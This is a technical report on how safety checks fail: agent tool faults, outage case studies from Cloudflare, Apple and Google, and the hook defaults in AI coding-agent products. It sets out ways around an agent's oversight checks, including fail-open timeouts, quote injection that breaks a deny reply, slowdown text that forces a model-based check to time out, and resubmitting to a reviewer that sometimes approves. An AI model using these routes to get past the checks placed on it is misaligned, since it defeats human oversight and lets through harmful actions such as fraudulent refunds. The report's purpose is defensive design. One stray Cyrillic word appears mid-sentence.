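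All these researchers tested systems they had built themselves, and many of the rule sets were small. Three groups found higher average success on the airline tasks, which makes the improvement more credible there but is only weak evidence about other businesses. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark with permissive tools, clear rules and tasks that tempt agents to break those rules, but did not find one.

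### When a tool call stalls

The gate experiments do not show what happens if the check has to wait for a service that does not answer. The nearest evidence comes from *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers made agents' tools fail. The agents reached the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. The researchers routed calls through a program that could pass a call on unchanged, return an error, corrupt the reply, delay the reply by 30 seconds, or never reply.

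The researchers used a language model to classify 57,240 discussions from 1,774 open-source MCP projects so that they could choose a realistic mix of faults. In the resulting mix, 71.2% of faults are error messages, 19.1% are wrong or malformed replies, and 9.7% are delays or silent drops. About nine in ten are permanent, meaning that they affect every later call in the run once they start. People may be more likely to report lasting faults than brief ones, so the researchers treat the mix as a stress test.

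They combined two open models from OpenAI, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, with three agent frameworks, 25 tasks and three repetitions. Each combination ran with no interposed program, with the program passing calls through, and with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. The completion rates with the program in place were:

| Framework | 20B, no faults | 20B, faults | 120B, no faults | 120B, faults |
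|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 100% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.7% |
| MCP-Bench | 100% | 94.7% | 100% | 90.7% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 97.3% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 88.0% |

Each figure comes from 75 runs, so the differences between frameworks are uncertain. The MCP-Bench agent also made more calls than the others and so encountered more faults. The rates combine all types of fault, so they do not show how often silent drops specifically stopped an agent.

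Each run had limits so that silent drops couldn't hold up the experiment forever. A run counted as a failure after 3,000 seconds or when it reached its framework's step limit (40 for two of the frameworks and 25 for LangChain). Of the larger model's 20 failures under faults, 18 ended at the time limit. The connection to the tools had its own timeout of 60 seconds, so the researchers kept the artificial delay below that. The 3,000-second limit is enough to finish an experiment, but 50 minutes is far too long to keep a customer waiting for a refund.

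Counting completed runs also overstates how well the agents coped. Another model graded the results, and the average task completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them. Among runs that finished under both conditions, the score fell almost as much, from 8.26 to 3.53. Some agents answered from memory when a tool failed, and a reader might not have noticed that anything was wrong.

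The agents tended to treat permanent faults as temporary. After a faulty call, they tried a different tool in 57% of cases, tried the same one again in 21%, and stopped using tools in 22%. One agent called the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

The refund agent would probably behave similarly if its check stalled, because it would see a tool call that does not return. If the check times out and the default decision is "deny", the agent may propose the refund again or offer store credit instead, so the default has to cover every tool that can move money. A timeout also does nothing about a fraud score that arrives promptly but is wrong, and wrong or malformed replies were about twice as common among the faults as delays and silence combined.

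The program that calls passed through took an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per call, far longer than any of the gates took to decide. An enforcement point that runs as a separate program may therefore use more of the time before the deadline than checking the rules does.

The completion rates themselves do not carry over to checks. A stalled check can stop every tool behind it, whereas a broken unit converter affects only the tasks that need it. A failed tool also usually leaves an action undone, but a check that fails open lets the action proceed. To learn how an outage would affect refunds, the shop's engineers would have to delay the fraud service's replies and count both the wrong payments and the stalled conversations.

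### Inputs that slow a model down

A model-based check can also stall because of its input. A model's response time grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens it generates. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, studied models that interpret a robot's camera images and help it decide what to do. They found that readable text in the scene, such as a sign, can make these models reason at much greater length before answering.

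In tests on three models, the most effective text made a response take 6.96 times as long. Printed text placed in front of a real camera slowed responses by up to 4.74 times. The attacker did not need access to the model's internals or the instructions the robot's developer had given it.

These models were choosing a robot's actions, not checking an agent's, so the size of the effect may differ for a refund check. But the customer writes part of the refund check's input. If a model-based check normally takes 0.7 seconds, a 6.96-fold slowdown would bring it to 4.9 seconds, past the four-second deadline.

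An attacker who can do this chooses which checks time out. The earlier formulas assumed every call times out with the same probability q, but here q would be close to 1 for the attacker's refunds and unchanged for other customers. If the default is "allow", a long enough delay gets the refund through without a verdict from the model. If the default is "deny" or "ask", the attacker gains nothing directly, though slow requests may still delay other customers' checks on the same server.

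A token cap limits the damage by stopping the model's output. In one example from Han and colleagues, the model kept writing until it reached the cap. The cap counts steps rather than time, like Wasmtime's fuel, so on a busy server the deadline can still pass before the model reaches the cap. The cap may also cut off the answer before the verdict, so the enforcement point has to apply the default decision. A guard model that returns only a label avoids most of these problems because it writes almost nothing.

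## Incidents in which a check stopped the system it protected

Iannillo and colleagues stalled an agent's tools rather than a check that runs before them. The best evidence on checks that stall or crash comes from outage reports published by companies that run large internet services. In four incidents between 2019 and 2025, a check at Cloudflare, Apple or Google held up harmless traffic or programs. None of these checks supervised an AI agent, but like the refund check, each judged an action before it went ahead.

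### Cloudflare, July 2019: a rule that blocked nothing

Cloudflare runs servers between websites and their visitors. Its web application firewall checks incoming requests against thousands of rules and blocks requests that look like attacks. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) gives the company's account of how one new rule took down the network.

At 13:42 UTC, Cloudflare released a rule against cross-site scripting, an attack that plants hostile code in a web page. The rule contained the backtracking pattern `.*.*=.*` and exhausted the processors that handled web traffic. It was running in "simulate" mode, which evaluates a rule on real traffic without blocking anything, so that engineers can measure its errors. This mode protects visitors from a rule's wrong verdicts but not from a slow rule, because the servers still have to evaluate it. The shop would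 run the same risk if it tested a new fraud check on live refunds and made each refund wait for the test to finish.

Several safeguards could have limited the damage. Weeks earlier, engineers had mistakenly removed a protection against excessive processor use while rewriting the firewall to use less processor time. The tests ran a huge number of requests through the rules and checked the verdicts against the expected ones, but did not check for runaway processor use. Cloudflare released most software in stages, starting with its own employees' traffic. Rule changes skipped these stages so the company could respond quickly to new attacks, and a change typically reached every Cloudflare machine worldwide within about 2.3 seconds.

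Cloudflare's firewall had no default decision for a rule that ran too long, so in effect it failed closed, although nobody had chosen that behavior. Requests waited for processors that were never free, visitors got an error page, and Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic.

The outage lasted 27 minutes. Engineers identified the firewall as the cause at 14:00, but they had trouble reaching the switch to turn it off because their login system ran on the network that had failed. At 14:07 they made the check fail open by hand, turning the firewall off worldwide, and traffic was back to normal by 14:09. Customers' sites then ran without the firewall until 14:52, although Cloudflare's other protections kept working.

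Cloudflare restored the protection against excessive processor use and inspected all 3,868 rules for similar patterns. It also planned to time every rule in its tests, switch to a regular expression engine with guaranteed limits on running time, and release rules in stages except during active attacks.

### Apple, November 2020: a slow server

A Mac checks the developer's digital signature on apps from outside Apple's App Store. The signature depends on a certificate that Apple issues and can revoke, for example if the developer ships malware or someone steals the signing key. A part of macOS called trustd checked whether Apple had revoked a certificate by querying an Apple server using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

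The server slowed down on 12 November 2020, the day Apple released a new version of macOS. According to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Responds to macOS Privacy Concerns*, Apple blamed a server misconfiguration that interfered with Macs storing the server's answers, and an unrelated fault in its content delivery network. CryptoHack, a cryptography site, attributes the slowdown to the load from millions of people upgrading. The misconfiguration and the upgrades may both have contributed, since a Mac without a stored answer has to query the server again.

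Apple designed this check to let an app open unchecked if the Mac was offline or something blocked the connection to the server. But Daring Fireball (2020), a blog about Apple, pointed out that the design did not seem to handle a server that was reachable but did not respond. Apps took minutes to launch, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Server Issues During Big Sur’s Launch Goobered Up Other MacOS Versions*. Developers quoted in *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020), on Michael Tsai's blog, found that blocking the connection fixed the problem.

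A slow server did more harm than an unreachable one because it produced no error. When a computer refuses a connection, the caller usually gets an error within milliseconds and can apply its default. When the server accepts the connection but doesn't respond, the caller waits until its own time limit expires. CryptoHack suggests that Apple's server was probably working just well enough to keep the default from taking effect. A copy of Apple's published code, *SecRevocationServer.c*, limits the wait for a response to three seconds, which is hard to reconcile with launches that took minutes, but the affected Macs may not have been running that version.

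On a shared server, a silent service also uses up the capacity to run checks. Suppose the shop receives ten refund requests a second and has 50 workers, each of which can run one check at a time. The average number of busy workers is the number of requests per second times the seconds each check takes:

| Fraud service | Time per check | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.2 s | 2 |
| Refuses connections | 0.01 s | 0.1 |
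| Silent, timeout of 2 s | 2 s | 20 |
| Silent, timeout of 10 s | 10 s | 100 |
| Silent, no timeout | unlimited | all 50 stuck after 5 s |

When the fraud-scoring service refuses connections, the shop's workers have less to do than when the service is healthy. When requests wait for a ten-second timeout, the shop needs twice as many workers as it has, so a queue builds up. Actions that do not need a fraud score wait in the same queue.

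Apple's server trouble lasted an hour and 49 minutes, from 11:54 to 13:43 Pacific time, according to the incident report Apple filed with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. An internal alert about timeouts did not reach the responsible team until 12:46, 52 minutes after the trouble began.

Apple then let Macs keep each answer for half a day instead of five minutes, according to Michael Tsai's blog. Someone who opens the same app every ten minutes during an eight-hour day would cause one check instead of 48. But a Mac might keep opening an app for up to half a day after Apple revoked its certificate.

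Apple also promised an encrypted protocol, "strong protections against server failure" and a way to opt out, within a year. Michael Tsai's blog post *Apple Memory Holes OCSP Preference* (2023) records that Apple had deleted these promises from its support page by late September 2023. The current page, *Safely open apps on your Mac*, still describes online revocation checks. Apple may still have improved its handling of failures. Another file of its published code, *TrustURLSessionDelegate.m*, defines a maximum of two timeouts and a one-minute backoff, but it is unclear whether Apple added them because of the outage.

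### Checks that wait for themselves

Apple left the revocation check unencrypted to avoid a circular dependency. An encrypted connection needs its own certificate, and the Mac might have to check with the same server whether that certificate was still valid.

In *Identifying system OCSP/CRL traffic in Network Extension*, the developers of a Mac security product say they suspect a loop of this kind. Their product holds each network connection while it verifies the signature of the program that opened it. Verifying a signature can require revocation data, which macOS fetches over a connection that the product is also holding. The product and macOS then wait for each other until a time limit expires and the product crashes.

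The refund check could create the same loop if it requested the fraud score through the agent's own tool gateway. The gateway would hold that request and run the check on it, and the check would then request another score. Cloudflare's engineers faced a related problem when they needed the failed network in order to log in and repair it.

### Whether browsers should ignore a failed check

Web browsers also use certificates to confirm that they have reached the right website. In the early 2010s, the major desktop browsers checked with the issuer whether a certificate was still valid. If the issuer didn't answer, the browser treated the certificate as valid. This is failing open, which engineers also call "soft-fail".

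Browser makers had practical reasons for this. A hotel's wireless network may show a secure login page while blocking every other address, including the issuer's, so a browser that required an answer could not display the page. Failing closed would also let an attacker take many websites offline at once by overloading one issuer's server.

In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on his blog ImperialViolet, Google Chrome engineer Adam Langley compared a soft-fail check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". A criminal who uses a revoked certificate must first intercept the victim's traffic, and can then usually block the revocation check too, so the check fails when it is needed. It also delays every visitor, with a median of about 300 milliseconds for a successful check and a mean of nearly a second.

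Langley did not want browsers to fail closed either. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) argued that the live check was not worth making for websites, but made an exception for signed programs, which are what Apple's check covers. An attacker can email somebody a malicious program without controlling their network. If the Mac checks the program's certificate, the attacker also has to block that check, which is much harder. The check is therefore useful even though it fails open.

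By this test, failing open would be less dangerous for the refund agent than for a browser, because a customer normally cannot cut the shop's connection to the fraud service. But fraudsters can wait for an outage and submit many refund requests before it ends. They may also be able to slow down a model-based check by writing a long complaint, in which case Langley's objection applies in full.

Chrome replaced most live checks with a list of important revoked certificates that Google sends to browsers in advance. To defeat the list, an attacker must block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, instead of only during the attack. Langley acknowledged that the list was incomplete and could not hold large numbers of revocations. Scott Helme's blog describes a later design called CRLite, which compresses information about all revoked certificates enough to store it in the browser.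 The browser can then fail closed, because looking up a certificate does not require network access.

According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020), Apple's macOS had apparently used a local list, updated every couple of weeks at most, before it relied on live checks. Live checks could block malware within minutes of a revocation, but they could also spread a mistake just as fast, as Mac users had recently seen after the accidental revocation of some old HP printer software.

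The shop could download a file of fraud scores every hour. The check would then make no external call, and engineers could replay a verdict from the refund, the policy and the version of the file. But the scores could be out of date. The download can also fail, so the shop would have to decide how old a file the check may use.

### Google Cloud, June 2025: blank fields in a policy

Companies that rent computing from Google manage it by sending requests to Google's APIs. A component called Service Control checks these requests against policies, including quotas on how much each customer may use. It runs separately in each region and reads its policies from a regional database.

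According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google added code for new quota checks to Service Control on 29 May and released it region by region. The staged release did not test the новый code, because it ran only in response to a certain kind of policy change and nobody had made one yet. On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, somebody added a policy with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. The new code tried to use a missing value and had no handling for the error, so Service Control crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

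Running copies in many regions protects against a broken machine, but here every copy ran the same code on the same data. A deterministic program that crashes on an input will crash on it every time, so neither restarting it nor switching to another copy helps.

The crashes made Service Control fail closed, and API requests returned errors. BTW Media reports that streaming and computing services that were already running mostly continued, but that customers had widespread trouble inspecting, changing or expanding them.

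Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. The new code had an off switch, and they had used it everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest, recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes, because the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database that held the policies.

An invented example shows how restarts can keep a system down after engineers have fixed the original fault. Suppose that 1,000 copies of a check start at once and each must load its policies from a database that can serve 100 of them per second. If they all waited patiently, the last would be ready after ten seconds. Now suppose that each copy gives up after two seconds and asks again, while the database keeps working through the old requests in order. In the first two seconds it serves 200 copies. The other 800 ask again, but 800 abandoned requests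 are ahead of them in the queue, and those take eight seconds to clear. From then on, 800 new requests arrive every two seconds and the database can process only 200:

growth of the queue = 800 − 200 = 600 requests every two seconds

No further copy ever gets its answer in time. If an operator instead starts 100 copies per second, all 1,000 are ready in about ten seconds. Google similarly limited how fast new copies started. It also moved some of the load to other databases. Service Control lacked randomized exponential backoff, which spreads retries over time.

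Google promised to add backoff, test error handling better, spread policy data gradually, and put new code behind switches that are off by default. It also promised to split Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that requests can continue if one check breaks. Failing open makes sense for quotas, since the worst result is that some customers exceed their limit for a while, but it would be dangerous for a check on who may read a customer's files. The published promise does not list which checks will fail open.

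### Cloudflare, November 2025: a limit with no plan behind it

Cloudflare's bot-management module uses a machine learning model to give each request a bot score, which estimates whether the request comes from a person or an automated program. Website owners can write rules that block requests based on this score. The model reads a file that lists its "features", the traits it uses to score a request, and Cloudflare sends a new version of the file to all its servers every few minutes.

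Cloudflare (2025) explains that on 18 November a change to database permissions made the query behind this file return duplicate rows. The module reserved memory for features in advance, so it had a fixed limit of 200. It normally used about 60, but the duplicates pushed the new file over the limit.

The outcome depended on which version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that passes on visitors' requests, a customer was using:

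- The newer proxy crashed. Its code used a Rust function called `unwrap`, which takes the result of an operation and stops the program if the result is an error. Visitors got an error page whenever their request depended on the bot module.
- The older proxy kept running, but gave every request a bot score of zero. Sites with rules to block bots turned away many real visitors. Sites that did not use the score saw no effect.

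The older proxy did less damage overall, but its failure was harder to recognize because a zero looks like an ordinary score. Zero happened to be at the suspicious end of Cloudflare's scale. The shop's fraud score runs the other way, so a fraud service that returned zero when it failed would make every customer look honest. A check needs a separate value for "no score" so that a failure isn't mistaken for a real score.

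Other Cloudflare products failed differently during the same incident. Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications, failed closed, so most people could not log in, though existing sessions kept working. The email security product lost one of its sources of information but kept delivering mail, with less accurate spam detection.

Cloudflare had updated only some of the machines running the database, so the same query produced a good file or a bad one depending on where it ran. At first the network failed, recovered and failed again, and engineers suspected an attack.

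Errors began between 11:20 and 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after engineers restored an earlier version of the file. A backlog of login attempts, made worse by retries, then slowed Cloudflare's customer dashboard for about 50 minutes. All systems were back to normal at 17:06. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, measured the error pages from outside, and its account of the crash agrees with Cloudflare's.

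In 2019 the firewall lacked a limit on processor use. In 2025 the bot module had a limit but no sensible way to continue when a file exceeded it. A bounded check needs both. The shop might cap the size of its own rule file like this:

```python
def load_rules(new, current):
    if len(new) > 200:
        alert("rule file too large, keeping the old one")
        return current
    return new
```

The alert matters because otherwise the shop could use outdated rules for months without noticing. The first file after a restart needs separate handling, since there may be no current rules to keep.

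Cloudflare said it would validate its own configuration files as strictly as files from customers, add more switches to turn features off, and review how each module of the proxy fails. It later described Snapstone, a system that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors them for problems and automatically reverses bad ones.

### What outage reports leave out

| Incident | What the check did | Trigger | Behaviour by default | Duration | Main changes |
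|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2019 | Looked for attacks in web requests | Pattern that used up the processors | Visitors got errors | 27 minutes | Processor limit restored, safer pattern engine, staged releases |
| Apple, 2020 | Asked whether a developer's certificate was still valid | Slow certificate server | Apps opened if the server was unreachable, hung if it was slow | 1 hour 49 minutes | Macs store answers for longer |
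| Google Cloud, 2025 | Compared API requests with policies and quotas | Blank fields in a policy | Requests got errors | 40 minutes to switch off the faulty code, up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one region | Isolated checks that fail open, gradual copying of data, backoff |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Scored requests as human or automated | File above a fixed limit | New proxy returned errors, old proxy gave every request a score of zero | About 3 hours for most traffic, over 5½ hours in all | Stricter validation, more off switches, gradual releases |

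All four incidents attracted attention because people could not use something. If the shop's fraud service goes down and its check fails closed, customers complain within minutes. A check that fails open lets the refunds through, so customers have no reason to complain, and the shop may see the losses weeks later without connecting them to the outage.

Scott Helme's experience with his own network suggests that such a failure can go unnoticed for a long time. Earlier in 2020 he had blocked all revocation checks, and his blog reports that everything kept working, even though Apple's certificate server was among the ten addresses his network blocked most often. During the Apple outage, many Mac users blocked the same server to get their apps working. CryptoHack expected many of them never to remove the block, because it had no visible effects that would give them a reason to.

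The harm from failing open is also hard to find in reports about checks that failed closed. Graham-Cumming gives the length of the 2019 outage to the minute, but does not count the attacks that reached customers' sites in the 45 minutes after engineers turned the firewall off. The shop therefore cannot learn from published incidents which default causes more harm. To find out, it would have to record every use of the default decision and later check how many of the refunds that passed that way were fraudulent.

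## What agent products do when a check fails

Companies that sell agent products have had to choose whether to allow or block an action by default when a check fails, with little published evidence on which choice causes greater losses. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, the code editor Cursor and GitHub's Copilot CLI all let customers attach a hook that runs before each tool call and can block it. They are mainly tools for programmers, but a shop could run its refund agent on one by connecting the payment system as a tool. If the hook hangs or crashes, all four let the call continue by default.

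The rows for Claude Code, Cursor and Codex in the table below draw on the vendors' reference pages (Anthropic's, Cursor's *Hooks* and OpenAI's *Hooks*). Two blog posts supply the rest: *Codex CLI Hooks* (Vaughan, 2026) describes what Codex does after a timeout, and *github copilot cli tips tricks part 4* (Wullems, 2026) describes Copilot. For comparison, the last two rows cover Kubernetes webhooks and Envoy, a program that can hold a web request while an outside service authorizes it.

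| Product and date of the documentation | Default timeout | After a timeout | After a crash or malformed answer | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, command and HTTP hooks (7 November 2026) | 600 s | Call continues to the normal permission flow | Same | Set `onFailure` to `"block"` (version 2.1.295 or later) |
| Cursor (4 September 2026) | "Platform default", no figure | Call continues | Call continues | Set `failClosed` to `true` |
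| Codex (26 May 2026) | 600 s | Call continues, according to Vaughan | Call continues, according to Vaughan | Catch errors inside the hook and exit with code 2 |
| Copilot CLI (March 2026) | 30 s | Call continues, according to Wullems | Call continues after a crash, according to Wullems | Catch errors inside the hook and return "deny" |
| Kubernetes admission webhook | 10 s | Kubernetes rejects the change | Same | Set `failurePolicy` to `Ignore` |
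| Envoy external authorization | 0.2 s | Envoy denies the request | Same | Set `failure_mode_allow` to `true` |

The ten-minute default in Claude Code and Codex is 150 times the shop's four-second deadline. Suppose the fraud service accepts the connection but never responds, and the hook has no time limit of its own. The customer waits ten minutes before Claude Code cancels the hook, discards its output and continues without a verdict. The refund may then go through unchecked.

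### What stands behind a failed hook

When a hook fails in Claude Code, the call is handled as if there were no hook, so whether it runs immediately depends on the permission mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions instead. Another mode bypasses the permission prompts. If the refund hook times out, Claude Code could therefore ask a person, have the classifier review the refund, or issue it without a prompt.

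Some sessions, such as those of background agents in Claude Code's non-interactive mode, have nobody who can approve a call. If a call there needs permission and no other hook grants it, Claude Code denies it.

According to GitHub's *hooks reference*, as of August 2026, the version of Copilot that runs on GitHub's servers starts with every tool permission granted and shows no permission dialogs. Wullems reports that when a hook fails in the command-line version, the call continues. If the server version does the same, the call would run without any further approval. The server version's firewall also blocks most outside addresses until an administrator adds an exception. Without one, a hook that consults the shop's fraud service would fail on every refund, so it might appear to work on an engineer's laptop but protect nothing on GitHub's servers. Wullems's description dates from March, and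 GitHub may have changed the behaviour since, so the shop would need to test it.

A few Claude Code hooks fail closed. The Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for developers who build their own agents, lets them write a check as a callback, a function inside their own program. If a callback that runs before a tool call times out, the tool call does not run. Anthropic says that callbacks that screen users' prompts fail closed because they may be acting as a policy gate. The same reason applies to command hooks, but they fail open.

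Another exception depends on what other software is installed. On Windows, Claude Code can block a call after a command hook fails if Git Bash, a Unix-style command line, is missing. The same hook, with the same settings, may stop blocking once somebody installs Git for Windows, which includes Git Bash. Setting `onFailure` explicitly removes this dependence on installed software.

### Why exit code 1 does not block

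When a command-line program ends, it gives the operating system a number called its exit code. By convention, 0 means success and anything else means failure. But a hook has to report both whether it ran properly and whether the tool call may go ahead. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all reserve exit code 2 for "block this action". They treat 1 as a broken hook, because many programs return 1 when they crash, as Python does after any uncaught exception.

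Here is the core of a hook that checks the fraud score:

```python
call = json.load(sys.stdin)
reply = requests.get(FRAUD_URL, params=call["tool_input"], timeout=2)
if reply.json()["score"] > 0.8:
    print("Fraud score too high", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)
```

This hook blocks risky refunds as long as the fraud service works. When the service is down, `requests.get` raises an exception, Python exits with code 1, and the refund continues. If the last line were `sys.exit(1)`, the usual way to signal failure, the hook would never block anything.

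The programmer could make the hook catch every exception and exit with code 2, which would turn the crash into a denial. That doesn't help if the product cancels the hook at its timeout or cannot start it, because the hook's code then can't set the exit code.

A hook can also exit with code 2 by accident. Python returns 2 when it cannot find the script, so a mistyped file name in `python3 check.py` blocks every call. A shell that cannot find `./check.sh` returns 127, and the calls go ahead. For some events, such as when the agent is about to finish, Claude Code treats an exit code of 2 as a sign of a broken hook instead of a block if the hook's only output is a missing-file error.

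The shop could make its hook fail closed in Claude Code with these settings:

```json
{"hooks": {"PreToolUse": [{
  "matcher": "mcp__payments__refund",
  "hooks": [{
    "type": "command",
    "command": "python3 /opt/shop/check.py",
    "timeout": 4,
    "onFailure": "block"
  }]
}]}}
```

Claude Code then blocks the refund if the hook cannot start, runs for more than four seconds, prints malformed JSON (the structured text format hooks use for replies), or returns any exit code other than 0 and 2. Plain text does not count as a failure, so a hook that prints the word "deny" and exits with 0 lets the call continue.

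The same setting works for HTTP hooks, which send the proposed call to a web address. A web server normally refuses a request with status code 403, "forbidden", but Claude Code treats any code outside the success range as an error in the hook. Without `onFailure`, the refund goes through even when the policy server answers 403. To block it, the server has to return a success code and put the denial in the body of its reply.

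Hooks that call an MCP tool have no such setting. If the tool's server is not connected or the tool returns an error, Claude Code continues. The shop would do better to run its check as a command or an HTTP hook.

### Reports from Cursor's users

Three bug reports on Cursor's forum show the problems each default can cause. Each report comes from one user, so they don't indicate how often such failures happen, but Cursor's staff confirmed the behaviour in all three.

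In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a user of Cursor 2.5.17 describes a hook that stopped the agent from running `git push`, which uploads code. The hook pasted the blocked command between quotation marks in its JSON reply to Cursor. This worked for a plain `git push`. But when the agent combined the push with a commit message that contained quotation marks and line breaks, the reply was no longer valid JSON. Cursor could not read it and ran the command, although the reply included the word "deny".

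A refund hook could make the same mistake by quoting the customer's complaint:

```python
# Breaks if the complaint contains a quotation mark
print('{"permission": "deny", "agent_message": "' + complaint + '"}')

# Works for any text
print(json.dumps({"permission": "deny", "agent_message": complaint}))
```

With the first version, a customer could switch off the check by typing a quotation mark. The user's workaround resembles the second version, since it leaves the formatting to a program that handles special characters. A Cursor employee agreed that failing open is the wrong default for security hooks. Cursor's documentation from September 2026 still lists failing open as the default, and recommends `failClosed` for security-critical hooks on MCP tools.

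*Agent Shell hard-locks*, a report from July 2026, describes how Cursor intermittently failed to start another user's hook. Because the user had set `failClosed`, Cursor blocked the agent's shell commands, while file edits and MCP tools kept working. The log showed the failed runs lasting 0 milliseconds with no exit code, whereas the same script normally finished in about a second. One window's log contained 163 of these errors. Reloading the window fixed the problem, and sometimes it went away on its own after a few minutes.

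Staff found two causes. Cursor sometimes ran a hook before the component that starts hooks was ready, and it could lose track of that component after the user moved an agent into an empty window. Staff later said that both were fixed, but that Cursor still treats its own failure to start a hook as a denial. The user had argued that Cursor should retry or report a recoverable error. A retry makes sense for a fault that clears up by itself, and people need to know whether a command was blocked under the policy or because Cursor failed. But letting the command run without the hook's decision would defeat the purpose of `failClosed`. The user kept the setting on, and staff also recommended this.

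The third report, *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, describes a hook that returned `null`, JSON's value for "nothing". Cursor used to treat this as permission. By version 3.4.17, in May 2026, it rejected the reply as invalid and blocked the action. Staff called this a bug and suggested returning an empty object, `{}`, until they fixed it. An update to Cursor had changed the verdict although the hook stayed the same, so a record for replay must also include the product's version.

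### Verdicts that products ignore

The shop's check returns "ask" for refunds over $100 after ten at night. Whether anybody gets asked depends on the product and the kind of hook:

| Hook that returns "ask" | Effect |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, before a tool call | Normally asks the user, even in auto mode |
| Cursor, before a shell command or an MCP tool | Asks the user |
| Cursor, general hook before any tool | Accepts the answer but does not enforce it |
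| Cursor, before starting a second agent | Denies the action |
| Codex, before a tool call | Marks the hook as failed and continues the call |

In Codex, as of May 2026, the $140 refund at half past ten would therefore go ahead unless Codex's own approval settings stopped it. The hook returns a valid verdict on time, but the enforcement point does not support that verdict. Until it does, the shop would have to return "deny" for these refunds and arrange the approval some other way.

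A hook may also never run. Codex skips a new or changed hook until somebody reviews it, and detects changes by fingerprinting the hook's definition. This protects users from hostile hooks in code they download. But an engineer who edits the definition, say to shorten the timeout, may switch off the check until somebody reviews it again. Codex warns about unreviewed hooks at startup, and administrator-managed hooks don't need review. Codex also accepts settings for model-based hooks but doesn't run the hooks, so a check of that kind copied from another product would do nothing.

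In Cursor, cloud agents do not support the hook for MCP tools, although the general hook that runs before any tool does work there. In Claude Code, a small error in the tool name can keep a check from running. To cover every tool on the payment server, the pattern must be `mcp__payments__.*`, because `mcp__payments` matches none of them.

`onFailure` and `failClosed` cannot help in these cases because no hook has failed. The cases fall under Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the reference monitor. OpenAI describes the hook that runs before Codex's tool calls as a guardrail, not a complete enforcement boundary, because Codex can often do the same work through a tool that the hook does not cover. Anthropic advises customers to enforce hard rules with Claude Code's permission system because the filter that decides when a hook runs is best-effort.

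### When a model does the reviewing

Codex can send approval requests to a second agent instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this reviewer handles only actions that would otherwise wait for a person, such as reaching a blocked network address. After a denial, Codex gives the main agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround.

Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action is unsafe. This matters because an agent may only need to retry a refund whose check timed out, but it needs a different plan if the refund was denied. Cursor, by contrast, treated its own fault as a denial.

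Codex also limits repeated attempts by stopping the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. OpenAI calls this a circuit breaker, although it counts denials, not service failures as an ordinary circuit breaker does.

The limit reduces the risk from a reviewer whose verdicts vary. If each attempt has the same 5% chance of passing as in the earlier resubmission example, stopping the agent after three attempts instead of twenty cuts its chance of success from 64% to:

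1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

The second limit catches an agent that mixes harmless requests with forbidden ones. If every other request is denied, starting with the first, the agent never gets three denials in a row, but its tenth denial comes at the nineteenth review and ends the turn. The agent could still try again in a later turn. Tailscale's Aperture, a gateway for AI traffic, can also stop agents from retrying a blocked request.

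Claude Code and Cursor can both run hooks in which a language model judges the proposed action. Cursor includes `failClosed` in its general hook settings. Anthropic offers `onFailure` only for command and HTTP hooks, which excludes Claude Code hooks that use an agent as the reviewer, even though these can take 60 seconds by default and up to 50 rounds of tool use. The shop could call a model from inside a command hook if it wanted the model to judge a complaint and failures to block the refund.

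### A formatter or a gate

The main argument for failing open is that a broken script should not stop the agent from working. Vaughan (2026) gives this reason for Codex's treatment of exit code 1 in *Hook Gotchas*. Wullems gives the same reason for Copilot, adding that users then have to monitor hook failures themselves. Google uses similar reasoning in promising to let API requests through when a quota check breaks.

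Whether the argument holds depends on what the hook does. Cursor's list of uses includes formatting code after an edit, collecting usage statistics, searching for secrets and controlling risky database operations. Anthropic's *hooks guide* likewise covers both automating repetitive tasks and enforcing project rules. One default cannot suit both a formatter and the refund check. If a formatter crashes, the code looks untidy until somebody runs it again, so stopping the agent would do more harm than the fault. The shop may lose money it cannot recover if the refund check crashes.

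A vendor could make hooks fail open by default if they run after an action and fail closed if they run before it. A gate has to run before the action, while a formatter usually runs after the edit, when there is nothing left to block. This would be right more often than a single default, but some hooks that run before an action are not gates. One of Cursor's examples replaces `npm install` with the stricter `npm ci`, and other hooks only write a log entry.

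Kubernetes and Envoy can fail closed more easily because their hooks have a narrower job. An Envoy authorization service exists to authorize requests, so a request that gets no answer has not been authorized. Kubernetes webhooks can also modify a change instead of judging it, and the early version of the interface ignored webhook failures by default. The stable version, introduced in 2019, rejects the change by default when a webhook fails. It also cut the default timeout from 30 seconds to ten, which limits how long a webhook that doesn't respond can delay each change.

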